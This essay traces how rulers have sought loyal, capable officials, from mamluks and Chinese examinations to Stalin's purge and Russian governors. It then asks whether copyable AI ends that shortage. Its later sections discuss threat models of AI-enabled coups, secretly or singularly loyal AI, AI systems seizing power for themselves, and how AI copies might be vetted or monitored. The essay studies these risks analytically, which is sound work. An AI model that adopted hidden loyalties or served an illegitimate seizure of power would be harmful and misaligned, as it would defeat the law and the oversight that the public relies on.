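# Copyable AI Labor and Rulers' Need for Loyal Officials

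## Why loyal, capable officials have been scarce

Rulers govern through other people, such as tax collectors, judges, police chiefs, colonels and engineers. People who can do these jobs well and whom the ruler can trust have nearly always been scarce. A computer can copy a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system much as it copies any other file, which raises the question of whether copying ends this shortage.

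A cadre is a trained and trusted body of officials, officers or specialists through whom a ruler governs. Three constraints have kept cadres small, and a remedy for one often makes another worse. The first is scarcity of ability, because few people in any population can run a province's finances or command a division, and other employers want the same people. The second is training time, since even a gifted recruit needs years of schooling and practice to become a useful officer, judge or engineer. The third is vetting, or finding out who is loyal. A ruler has to assess each person individually and from the outside, and the assessment can go out of date because people acquire families, patrons and grievances, and they notice when the ruler looks weak.

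The early Red Army had all of these problems at once. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) reports that former tsarist officers filled about three quarters of its commanding posts in 1918, because the Bolsheviks had too few trained officers of their own. The new regime doubted these men's loyalty, so it also gave each unit a political commissar, who had the same authority as the commander and could countermand his orders. This let the Bolsheviks fill the posts without waiting to train new officers, but it required two men for every command.

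Economists and political scientists call the wider difficulty the principal-agent problem. An agent acts for a principal but has different aims, and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. False reporting is a common form of the problem. The historian Roger Reese describes a case in a 2014 article for HistoryNet. While Stalin was purging the army's officers in the late 1930s, the armed forces exaggerated how many they had lost, perhaps hoping to persuade him to stop. Stalin could not practically count the officers himself, and any inspectors he sent would also be agents whose reports someone had to check.

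### Slave soldiers

From the ninth century onward, many Muslim rulers addressed the vetting problem by acquiring soldiers who had no one else to be loyal to. The caliph al-Mutasim had seen his brother's troops desert in a civil war, and according to History Today's *Masters and Mamluks*, slave soldiers were the answer to such treachery. The Arabic word for such a soldier, mamluk, means "one owned". Most were captured or bought from beyond the caliphate's borders, many as children.

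Pipes, in *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery*, divides the method of military slavery into deracination, isolation and indoctrination. A mercenary or an ally usually arrived with his tribe and kept his old attachments. A slave arrived alone in a strange country and had to accept whatever attachments his master offered. The master could also choose slaves individually, which he could not do with a hired tribe. Recruits then studied religion, archery and horsemanship for years, and when they were ready to fight, their masters doubled their pay. A verse that opens Pipes's *Slave Soldiers and Islam* (1981) expresses the hope behind this method: "One obedient slave is better than three hundred sons", since the sons want their father dead.

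Military slavery did not shorten training. Mercenaries came ready for battle, but a ruler had to buy and train slaves long before he needed them. The system was also expensive, and Pipes counts the price of new recruits among the causes of medieval Egypt's economic decline.

The most serious problem was political. Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* argues that the isolation meant to secure the mamluks' loyalty undermined it. Trainers drilled cadets to compete and kept them away from the local population, and the cadets came to both look down on civilians and fear them. They saw themselves as a caste entitled to a large share of the state's revenue in return for protecting it. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, imported more than a thousand Turkish mamluks as a bodyguard because his relatives were quarrelling and his army had split into factions. He died in 1249. His son Turan Shah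 left his base in upper Mesopotamia to claim the throne, intending to replace the mamluk officers with trusted men of his own. The officers killed him on 2 May 1250, and the regime that grew out of the coup lasted until 1517.

Any loyalty these men had felt toward the father did not pass to the son. This happened more than once, and Pipes counted about fifty rulers who had begun as military slaves. Some mamluks also became less isolated. The lack of family ties had been the chief mark of their slavery, but Yosef (2012) describes a small, favoured group who could bring their relatives into the sultanate. The Ottoman sultans, who raised their janissary corps from the sons of Christian families in the Balkans, faced a similar problem. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II had to fight the janissaries to get rid of them, and he executed thousands afterwards.

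### China's examinations

The Chinese state tried to increase the supply of capable officials. It began choosing officials by written examination in 605, and under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368 to 1911) the examinations became the main way into the elite. Candidates took a local licensing test, then a provincial examination held every three years, then a national one in the capital, followed by a final ranking in the palace. There were no public schools, so families and clans paid for the preparation, and the emperor could draw on an enormous pool of men he had not paid to educate.

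The pool of examination candidates in China grew quickly. Elman's *Examination Systems, China* puts the number of licentiates, the men who had passed the licensing test, at about 30,000 in 1400 and perhaps 500,000 in 1600. His *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion* (2014) counts about 4.5 million men competing at the local level by 1850, of whom 150,000 reached the provincial examinations. Only about one candidate in a hundred ever earned a post.

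Training still took a long time. A serious candidate had to memorise more than 400,000 characters of text, according to SACU, a British society for understanding China. The memorising also provided some vetting, because the classics repeatedly presented the scholar as a servant of the dynasty. But a man's essay about duty is weak evidence of how he will behave when he runs a tax office in a distant province. To prevent cheating, the state had clerks recopy every script so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and it made the sons of officials in the capital sit the examination in their home prefecture. Even so, in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu province for selling degrees. Grading was also poor, because examiners had too many essays to read any of them carefully. Elman calls the final rankings haphazard.

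The examinations had another drawback, which appeared only when the state ended them. Reformers blamed them for rewarding recitation over science and engineering, and the court abolished them in September 1905. Each prefecture had a fixed quota of men who could pass the entry-level test. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015) compares high-quota and low-quota prefectures before and after the abolition, using data on 262 prefectures and the home prefectures of 1,277 registered revolutionaries. After 1905, a prefecture one standard deviation higher in quota per head (measured in logarithms) was 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce revolutionaries, which is about half the average rate. Such prefectures were also more likely to see early uprisings in 1911, the year of the revolution that ended imperial rule.

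The lists cover only members of the major national groups, so they miss most of the people who took part. Still, quotas had no such relation to the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, which makes it less likely that high-quota places were simply more rebellious. Bai and Jia think the most likely explanation is that abolition hurt commoners who had hoped to rise through the examinations. If they are right, the examinations had given millions of people who never held office a reason to tolerate the dynasty, and a ruler who changes how he staffs the state can lose that support along with his old officials.

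### Stalin's cadres

In a speech to graduates of the Red Army's academies on 4 May 1935, Stalin said that the Soviet Union no longer lacked machines but lacked people who could use them. With enough such people, he said, its factories, farms and army would produce results three or four times as great. He replaced the old slogan, "technique decides everything", with "cadres decide everything", which is also the speech's title (Stalin, 1935). He used "cadres" broadly, for any workers who had mastered their equipment. He also described an incident from his exile in Siberia, when some thirty men went to pull timber from a flooded river and one drowned. The others hardly cared, and one hurried off to water his mare, telling Stalin that men can always be replaced, but "just try and make a mare". Stalin told the story to rebuke officials who treated their staff as replaceable.

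Two years later he began the purge of his own officer corps. Zakharov and Sonin traced what happened to the roughly 1,860 men who held general-grade ranks in 1936. The secret police arrested 1,085 of them, and at least 780 were executed before the end of 1939. The table gives Zakharov and Sonin's count for the army's command ranks. "Repressed" means the officer was executed, went to a labour camp or died before sentencing, so it leaves out men the police arrested and later released.

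| Rank | Officers in 1936 | Repressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Army commander (both grades) | 35 | 31 | 89% |
| Corps commander | 113 | 97 | 86% |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 60% |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 46% |

Stalin's purge of the officer corps was a crude form of mass vetting because he had little information to go on. Zakharov and Sonin find that the risk was higher for officers from certain ethnic minorities, especially Latvians, and for officers with foreign contacts, such as those who had visited Germany on official business. The arrests did not cluster around the supposed plotters, as they should have if Stalin had been pursuing a plot he knew about. Many former subordinates of Marshal Tukhachevsky, the most prominent victim, were unharmed. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive, and that Stalin removed whole categories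 of generals because he could not tell which ones might turn on him. Scholars disagree about whether he also targeted the most capable officers, as predicted by models in which competent subordinates are more dangerous.

Replacing the officers was slow. By Reese's figures, the army was short of some 10,000 officers before the purge reached it in the spring of 1937, 39,100 by the following January and 73,000 at the end of 1938. Until then, a young officer had typically spent four years at a military school. The army commissioned 158,147 officers from 1938 to 1939. Almost 78,000 of them were junior lieutenants with six months' training or less, and another 62,800 had taken shortened courses of one or two years. *Red Army*, a United Press Association cable of June 1938, reported that the defence commissar had made 10,000 cadets lieutenants before they finished their courses. One week before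 the German invasion of June 1941, the army had 439,143 officers, 67,000 too few. Half of them had served for two years or less, and lieutenants as young as 19 commanded some companies and even battalions.

Stalin's purge explains only part of the Red Army's shortage of trained officers. The army grew from 1.3 million men in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941, and no system of four-year schools could have kept up. Drawing on the opened archives, Reese estimates that the purge removed at most 12.5 percent of officers, where historians once thought it had removed as many as half. Nearly a third of the officers whom the party expelled and the army discharged had regained their posts by mid-1940. The losses were heaviest at the top, where officers were hardest to replace quickly. The army could train a lieutenant in six months if it had to, but its academy for armoured forces took men who were already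 captains and majors and taught them command for three more years.

### Some terms from AI

A large language model, the kind of AI system most relevant to office work, is a huge set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over enormous quantities of text and practice tasks until the model's output is good, which takes a great deal of money and computing. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and everyone else has to use it through someone who can. Copying the file takes no more skill than copying any other.

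A copy, also called an instance, is one running session of a trained model. Many copies can run at once from the same weights. They start with identical abilities and tendencies, but their work differs because they receive different instructions and documents. The weights normally stay fixed while a copy works, so what one copy learns during a task does not reach the others unless someone passes it on.

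An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. To check a budget, for example, it might open the spreadsheet, run a calculation, and use the result to decide which file to open next. In the term "principal-agent problem", "agent" instead means anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as a governor or a lawyer.

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and companies usually charge by the token. A 750-word memo is about 1,000 tokens. An agent that drafts the memo may use many times that number, because every document it reads and every intermediate step it writes also counts.

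Inference compute is the chip time spent running a trained model, as opposed to training it. A ruler who holds the weights can copy them as often as he likes, but every token uses inference compute, so his supply of chips limits how many copies he can run at once.

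## The trade-off between loyalty and competence

Rulers have had poorly qualified staff partly because qualified people were scarce, but some rulers also pass over able people they could have appointed. The usual explanation is the loyalty-competence trade-off, the tendency of insecure rulers to appoint less able subordinates because able ones are more dangerous to them. These rulers accept worse government in the hope of staying in power longer.

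### A vizier who can judge plots

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first formal model of this trade-off in autocracies, published in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A vizier was the chief minister of a Muslim court. Sonin also co-wrote the study of Stalin's purge.

The ruler first chooses how competent his vizier will be. A plotter then offers the vizier a reward for betraying the ruler. The plotter may be strong or weak. The vizier has to judge which before he chooses a side, and a competent vizier judges better. If the vizier joins a strong plotter, the ruler falls and the vizier collects his reward. If he joins a weak one, the ruler survives and punishes him.

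A ruler wants a vizier with good judgement, but the vizier can use that judgement to join a plot that is likely to succeed. A vizier with poor judgement cannot tell a serious conspiracy from a hopeless one, so if most are hopeless, his safest course is to refuse them all and stay loyal.

A simplified version of the game, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose that a loyal vizier can stop any plot, and that a successful betrayal would gain him as much as a failed one would cost him. He should then join a plot only if he thinks it more likely than not to succeed. Let *p* be the share of plotters who are strong, and *a* the chance that the vizier judges a plotter correctly. When he judges a plotter to be strong, the probability that he is right is

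*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

This is more than one half exactly when *a* is greater than 1 − *p*. If only 10% of plotters are strong, the ruler can safely employ a vizier whose judgement is correct up to 90% of the time. If 30% are strong, the limit drops to 70%. A weak ruler therefore has to give up more competence than a secure one, because when strong plotters are common, even a vizier with middling judgement can be confident enough to betray.

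Harsher punishment helps the ruler up to a point. If a vizier would lose three times as much from a failed plot as he would gain from a successful one, he has to be 75% sure the plot will succeed before he joins. If 30% of plotters are strong, the ruler can then employ a vizier who judges their strength correctly 87.5% of the time. But the ruler can punish the vizier only if the plot fails, so the better the vizier's judgement, the less he has to fear. A vizier with perfect judgement could ignore the threat.

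Rewards for loyalty have a different weakness. The ruler can promise a fortune to a vizier who stands by him, but once the danger has passed, the ruler has no further reason to pay, and no court can make him. Egorov and Sonin think dictators' inability to make binding promises is one reason democracies tend to have more talented people in government.

One of the paper's two authors later called it a "toy model" in a Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013). He compared it to the simplified atoms in school physics, which give a rough idea of how things work but are little use for precise estimates. The description is fair, since nobody can measure a real vizier's judgement or count the strong plotters at a real court.

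Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a newer model that has no outside plotter. In this model, the right-hand man can himself try to take the ruler's place through a palace or military coup, and the ruler may prefer to have no right-hand man.

### Subordinates with somewhere else to go

A subordinate can also ruin a ruler by doing nothing. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models this possibility. In each period the ruler hires either a competent or an incompetent subordinate. The subordinate has an ordinary task, such as running economic policy, and decides how loyal to be. His loyalty determines how likely the ruler is to survive. If the ruler falls, the next ruler may hire the subordinate.

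That last possibility is the subordinate's outside option, and it is worth more to an able person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a post is worth 100 to whoever holds it. An able finance minister has an 80% chance that the next ruler will keep him, so he loses 20 on average if the present one falls. A mediocre minister has a 10% chance, so he loses 90 on average. The mediocre minister will therefore take far greater risks to save the ruler, though he may like him no better than the able minister does. The former tsarist officers who commanded Red Army units in 1918 had such an outside option because the new regime needed their skills.

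Two predictions follow. Rulers who care a great deal about economic performance will hire abler people and have shorter reigns. Rulers who care more about the distant future will hire incompetent people more often, because they have to stay in power to enjoy that future. Zakharov concludes that longer reigns should not go with better economic performance, and he considers this consistent with observation.

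*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to armies. An army can overthrow a dictator or stand aside while a crowd or a rebel force does so. According to this argument, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to fight for the old one. The exception is when a radical movement threatens everyone in the ruling elite. Officers who expect the rebels to destroy them have to fight for the regime, so the ruler has less to fear from a competent army.

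The two explanations imply different remedies. If able subordinates betray a ruler because they are good at judging whether a plot will succeed, he can try to keep them ignorant of his enemies' strength. If they stand aside because the next ruler will want them, he has to make sure that nobody else would employ them. The founders of the mamluk system tried to do this by buying foreign boys who had no family or friends in the country.

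### A worked example

A ruler may do better with a less able official who is also less likely to betray him. Suppose, for illustration, that an able vizier produces 100 units of whatever the ruler wants, perhaps tax revenue, and has a 45% chance of betraying him successfully. A mediocre vizier produces 60 and has a 5% chance. If a successful betrayal leaves the ruler with nothing, the able vizier is worth 100 × 0.55 = 55 to him on average, and the mediocre one is worth 60 × 0.95 = 57. The ruler therefore chooses the mediocre vizier, gaining 2 units on average but giving up 40 whenever neither vizier would have betrayed him.

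Now suppose the ruler can hire staff who are as productive as the able vizier but have a chance *q* of failing him completely. They are worth 100 × (1 − *q*), which is more than the 57 he can expect from the better of the two viziers if *q* is below 43%.

That threshold is high because the example counts only lost output when a ruler falls. Deposed rulers often also lose their property, their freedom or their lives. Let *L* be this further loss, in the same units. The new staff are then the best choice only if *q* is below (43 + 0.05*L*) / (100 + *L*).

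| Further loss if the ruler falls (*L*) | Value of able vizier | Value of mediocre vizier | New staff must fail less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 57 | 43% |
| 100 | 10 | 52 | 24% |
| 300 | −80 | 42 | 14.5% |

As *L* grows, the threshold approaches 5%, the mediocre vizier's rate of betrayal. A ruler who cares only about survival gains nothing from extra output, so he will accept brilliant staff only if they are no more likely to betray him than a loyal but mediocre official. Copies of an AI model would have to meet the same standard.

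A ruler can also raise *L* by his own actions. In a later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin model a dictator who represses his opponents. Repression makes him safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence when choosing subordinates, and he makes more bad decisions. Egorov and Sonin offer this as an explanation for disasters such as Saddam Hussein's attack on Kuwait, where better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop the leader.

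### Argentina's secret police

These models are hard to test because loyalty is hard to observe and few records show how able a ruler believed his subordinates to be. Some indirect evidence comes from *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research on when cabinet ministers in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa lost their posts. A minister's risk of dismissal rises at first, then falls once he is entrenched. This pattern fits a ruler who sees his ministers becoming able to stage a coup and dismisses them before they can. The paper argues that rulers' fear for their own survival explains much of the incompetence in these governments. But dismissal dates are better evidence of fear than of incompetence, because they reveal little about how able the ministers were.

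Argentina's last dictatorship left much better records. Scharpf and Gläßel (2019), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, studied Intelligence Battalion 601, the army unit that directed the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. They collected the career records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, and used a government report published in 2015 to identify the 152 who served in the battalion. They measured ability by each officer's place in his graduating class. Argentina was a good place for the test because the army promoted largely on merit and the country had no sharp ethnic or religious divisions, so a ruler could not just recruit from a favoured group.

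Weaker officers were more likely to join the battalion. For an otherwise average infantry officer, the estimated chance of serving in it was 2.5% if he had graduated at the top of his class and 9% if he had graduated at the bottom, or 3.6 times as high. Both estimates are quite uncertain, with ranges of 2 to 4% and 5 to 14%. Class rank predicts only a small part of who served, and over nine in ten of the lowest-ranked officers never did.

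Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern to the officers' motives. The Argentine army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over for promotion, and those with poor academy results rarely got the advanced training that led to senior posts or good civilian jobs. Officers with better prospects avoided secret police work because it was unpleasant, but those who expected the army to discharge them could use it to prove their commitment. The battalion had no special entry requirements. Officers could ask to serve there, and the general staff decided whether to accept them.

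The regime rewarded members of the battalion, who stayed in the army about 16 months longer and retired at higher ranks than officers of similar class rank and year. Weaker members were more likely to start in the department that carried out kidnappings, where the junta most needed obedience.

These results agree with Zakharov's mechanism, because the recruits who worked hardest for the regime had the worst prospects elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that rulers deliberately choose mediocrity, since the underachievers volunteered and the generals may have accepted them only because few others applied. Scharpf and Gläßel also stress that the regime kept its best officers in the regular army, so it gave up competence in one unit but not everywhere. *The secret police playbook*, a summary of their later book, contrasts their findings with the common belief that ideological extremists fill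 such organisations. The book adds cases from Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and The Gambia.

### Russia's governors

Researchers can test for this trade-off in Russia using the ruler's own decisions. In late 2004, after the Beslan school hostage crisis, Vladimir Putin abolished elections for regional governors. The presidential administration appointed them from 2005 to 2012, which allows a comparison of the governors it kept with those it dismissed.

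Supporters of the change said it would let governors concentrate on their regional economies. Reuter and Robertson (2012), in *Subnational Appointments in Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that the Kremlin instead favoured officials who could deliver votes over those who were good at policy, because even an authoritarian regime wants a convincing victory at the polls. In their data on appointments, a governor's ability to mobilise votes for the ruling party, United Russia, strongly affected whether he kept his post, and his region's economic development mattered much less.

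Rochlitz (2016), in *Political Loyalty vs Economic Performance*, followed 160 governors in 81 regions and estimated how votes and growth affected a governor's chance of staying in office in a given year. The table compares a poor result (the 10th percentile) with a good one (the 90th), holding everything else at its average.

| | Poor result | Chance of keeping post | Good result | Chance of keeping post |
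|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Russia's margin, regional election | 10.9 points | 81.1% | 52.3 points | 96.9% |
| United Russia's margin, national parliamentary election | 12.5 points | 75.2% | 60.7 points | 94.7% |
| Region's average yearly growth under the governor | 1.2% | 93.3% | 8.8% | 82.2% |

Russian governors whose regions had faster economic growth were more likely to lose their jobs. The Kremlin officially judged governors by as many as 319 indicators, but those whose regions had higher unemployment and crime were more likely to stay, at least when Rochlitz controlled for votes and the governor's popularity.

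Rochlitz doubts that the Kremlin was removing capable men before they became rivals, as the vizier model would suggest. Hardly any governor in the period could plausibly have challenged Putin, and Putin's own popularity depended on growth until at least 2010. Rochlitz thinks the penalty was a side effect of how governors won elections. They relied on political machines, networks of local bosses who could deliver votes, and these worked best in towns with a single large employer. Workers there depended on the company for their pay and often for housing or childcare, so managers could pressure them to vote as instructed. Many of these companies were inefficient and survived on subsidies, so a governor who modernised his region's economy would have weakened the machine that kept him in office.

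On this reading, the Kremlin was rewarding one skill, running a political machine, at the expense of another. That skill is not the same as loyalty. Rochlitz cites earlier research that found governors with stronger machines were slower to join United Russia. This fits Zakharov's idea of outside options, since these governors had power of their own and needed the Kremlin less.

Later work has weakened Rochlitz's economic finding. Reuter and Turovsky (2022), in *Vote Mobilization, Economic Performance and Gubernatorial Appointments in Russia*, extended the data to 2020 and confirmed that votes for the regime help governors keep their posts. They also found hints that falling unemployment and rising investment help, the opposite of what Rochlitz found, but these economic results changed with the statistical method.

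Koenig (2019) found that appointing governors had no effect on the regions' economic performance between 2000 and 2012. If the Kremlin was sacrificing competence for loyalty, the harm did not show up in regional economies during those years, though Rochlitz expects the damage from propping up old industries to be slow. Koenig also found that election rigging rose under the appointment system, but less where the governor was an appointee with connections. He thinks the most likely reason is that the Kremlin was less uncertain about these governors' loyalty. Governors whom the Kremlin already trusted had less need to prove themselves by rigging elections.

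### Rulers who promote able people

Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev reject the idea that rulers gain from mediocre guards. In their model, as Scharpf and Gläßel describe it, a ruler always does better to hire skilled guards and limit their resources. He ends up with incompetent ones only when he mistakes them for competent ones. The early Red Army's political commissars were a similar compromise, because they let the Bolsheviks use skilled tsarist officers without trusting them to act alone.

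China is the best-known example of an autocracy that has promoted officials for performance. Its provincial leaders signed contracts with economic targets, and Rochlitz cites studies, beginning with one by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou in 2005, which found that officials whose regions grew faster were more likely to be promoted. He suggests that the Communist Party could do this because it had no regional or national elections to win and so did not need political machines.

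Remington, Yakovlev and colleagues (2020), in *Career Trajectories of Regional Officials*, argue that Moscow and Beijing both face a choice between fixed rules, such as regular rotation and rewards for performance, and a personal following of loyalists. They point out that power has become more centralised and personal in both countries, so the Chinese findings from the years of fast growth may not describe how Beijing chooses officials today.

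China's top politicians may have promoted competent officials without giving up loyalty. In *Political Selection in China* (2015), Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim studied the careers of provincial leaders and found that economic growth improved a leader's chances of promotion more when the leader had personal connections to top politicians. Their explanation is that connections make junior officials loyal, so top politicians can promote the able ones among them with less fear of losing their own positions.

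## The argument that copying removes the shortage

Military slavery, examinations and purges all dealt with officials one at a time. A sultan had to buy and train each mamluk, China's examiners had to grade each essay, and Stalin's secret police had to arrest generals individually. According to the argument about AI, a ruler could train and check a single system and then copy it as often as he needs. Written as a list of premises, the argument is:

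1. A ruler needs staff who are both skilled and loyal.
2. Such people are scarce because he has to find, train and vet each one separately.
3. Whoever holds a trained AI system can duplicate it, skills and dispositions intact, for the cost of running the copies.
4. The copies can do the work.
5. The ruler can establish the system's obedience once, and the result holds for every copy.
6. Building, running and checking the system does not create a new group of people who are themselves scarce and hard to trust.

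If all six hold, the ruler's shortage of loyal and capable staff ends.

The first two premises describe the past, and the history of the mamluks and the Red Army largely supports them. The other four are about AI, and each may be only partly true. If the copies can do only desk work, the shortage ends only for desk work. If premise 5 fails, the ruler has plenty of capable staff but no more reason to trust them than he had to trust human officials. If premise 6 fails, he needs far fewer people but depends more on those who remain.

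### Where the argument comes from

Premises 3 and 5 both appear in Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). A whole brain emulation would be software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Nobody has built one, but Shulman asked what would follow if somebody did and could then copy it like any other program.

Shulman proposed a way to keep the copies loyal. The owner saves the emulation at one moment, so every copy of that saved version starts with the same motives. The owner puts some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and examines the software directly as it runs. Copies might still change their minds as their experiences diverge, so the owner deletes each one after a short period of work and starts a fresh one from the saved version. Shulman wrote that someone could copy such a saved state billions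 of times to staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". He thought this ability could be used to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

The scheme works only if the emulations accept deletion, and most people would rather escape. Shulman therefore expected it to favour minds that care more about their group's shared aims than about their own survival, and he called such a group a superorganism. A superorganism helps a ruler only if it shares his aims. The mamluks were also a close-knit group, and they did not always share their sultan's aims.

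In an Oxford seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general, not only to copied human brains. Language models already work in a similar way, because each new session starts from the same weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a completely loyal version of a model and keep restarting its AI staff from it.

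A copy that has spent a month on a province's tax records is useful because of what it has learned, and resetting it deletes that knowledge. For long jobs, Shulman suggested saving a new version once the copy has learned what it needs. But the ruler has tested only the old version, so he must either test the new one or trust that the month's work has not changed its loyalties.

The economic case for premise 3 comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes hypothetical companies in which AI systems do all the work, with copies of the chief executive as managers. Such a firm could copy its best engineer a million times, including the judgement and unwritten know-how that people acquire only through years on the job. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. Because it would pay to train the system only once, it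 could afford far more training than any employee gets, such as the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. Patel called the essay loose speculation and said he was 25% sure that it roughly described how such firms would work.

The saving from copying grows with the size of the staff. Let *c* be the cost of finding, training and vetting one official, and *F* the cost of training and checking one model. Preparing *n* people costs *cn*, while preparing *n* copies costs *F*, however large *n* is. Copies are cheaper to prepare once *n* is greater than *F*/*c*. In the table, *c* is $100,000 and *F* is $2 billion. Both figures are invented, and they leave out wages and the cost of running the copies.

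| Size of staff | Preparing people | Preparing a model | Model's cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | $2 billion | $2 million |
| 20,000 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $2 billion | $2,000 |

On these figures, a ruler who wants only a dozen good generals should train a dozen people, unless he can use a model that someone else has already trained. That would spare him most of *F*, but he would have to trust whoever made the model, which is a problem for premise 6.

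Patel also claimed that the principal-agent problem would disappear inside an automated firm, because no employee would pursue private aims. In a note, he added that the problem would get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and the human shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. A ruler with a staff of AI copies would be in the shareholders' position.

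### Singular loyalty

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, consider whom the copies would serve in a state. They start from premise 1, noting that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. This reliance spreads power through society, and people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on rulers. AI could remove that check if its developers gave it what the report calls singular loyalty, meaning open obedience to one person or small group ahead of the law or the institution. (A system with a secret loyalty would hide whom it served.) A ruler staffed by singularly loyal AI could eventually do without even the allies who helped him take power.

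Singular loyalty is hard to distinguish from ordinary obedience. An AI clerk that puts the law first and one that puts the president first will act the same on most days, because most of the president's instructions are legal. They differ only when the president gives an illegal order, so testers can't tell them apart without including such an order.

The report describes three ways such loyalty could arise. In one, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Managers reject further ethical limits because those would slow the work, so the system obeys even legal orders that could later help someone stage a coup. In another, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. In the last, a popular president openly demands AI staff who put his directives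 first. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let him go ahead.

Davidson and his co-authors expect considerable pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armies and governments, and do not expect singular loyalty by default. They largely assume premise 4, because they were writing about AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers.

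Their warning does not require premise 5 to be true either. A ruler who wrongly believes his AI systems are loyal could still stage a coup with them, and the Forethought report suggests that the coup might succeed, at least until the systems seized power for themselves. His mistaken confidence could therefore endanger everyone else, but it would not end his shortage of staff he can trust.

An AI system loyal only to the ruler also has to recognise the ruler. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, notes that Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to. A human bodyguard knows the ruler's face and voice, but if the AI copies rely on a password or an account, anyone who steals those credentials could command the whole staff.

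### Copying skill and copying loyalty

A ruler who copies a model for its skills also copies its dispositions, including any tendency to refuse orders. Anthropic shares Forethought's worry that AI could make unnecessary the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, which people have needed to seize power illegitimately. The company therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself asks.

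If that training works, a ruler with a million copies of Claude has a million officials who will refuse the same order. With human officers, he could look for a colonel who was willing to obey. Copying Claude would end his shortage of skilled officials but worsen his shortage of loyal ones. To get both skill and loyalty, he would need a model trained to obey him, or the weights of another model and engineers who could retrain it.

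*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI systems can only simulate the loyalty, honour and sacrifice that strong states draw on, and that governments have no effective way to punish these systems. It also argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

The point about simulation need not matter much to a ruler, because he needs dependable behaviour, whatever the motive. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a loyal vizier is one who does not join a plot against the ruler, and he may stay out of it from fear. The point about punishment matters more. Harsher punishment allowed the ruler in that model to employ a more competent vizier than he otherwise could, but a copy has no estate or family to lose, so a ruler who doubts its disposition cannot make up for that with threats.

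### Vetting a person and vetting a model

A ruler vets a person from the outside, and the person remembers each test. The ruler can give a model the same temptation a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one detail each time. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that AI could be more transparent than people, which would make it easier to verify how a system works. He also cautioned that people may doubt a model's advice on regulating its maker if that advice suits the company. A model has no relatives or home province to favour, but it may favour its maker, so the ruler has to vet the maker as well.

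Vetting mistakes also have different results for human officials and copied AI. If 5% of the people who pass a ruler's checks are disloyal, a staff of 1,000 contains about 50 traitors, who may not know about one another. If the staff is instead 1,000 copies of one model that passed the checks but has a 5% chance of being disloyal, there is a 95% chance that none are traitors and a 5% chance that all are. The average is 50 in both cases, but a ruler is much more likely to survive 50 scattered traitors than a staff made up entirely of them.

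### Monitoring and substitution

A ruler can also keep his officials and use AI to watch them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*. They distinguish monitoring, which deters officials from shirking or conspiring, from substitution, which removes the officials.

Gunitsky's example of monitoring is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. As an example of substitution, he cites Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, who has said that some of its news anchors are not real people. She was pleased that they need no salary and that the police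 will never search their homes. But an anchor reads words that other people have chosen, so this example is weak evidence that AI could replace a governor or a general.

Monitoring relies on fewer of the premises. Premise 4 has to hold only for the work of watching officials, whom the ruler still has to find and train. Monitoring somewhat eases the loyalty-competence trade-off, because a ruler who expects to notice early signs of betrayal can risk appointing an abler minister. The Red Army's political commissars served the same purpose but required a second man for every command. Software can read officials' messages more cheaply, and it both monitors the officials and replaces the analysts who would otherwise do the reading.

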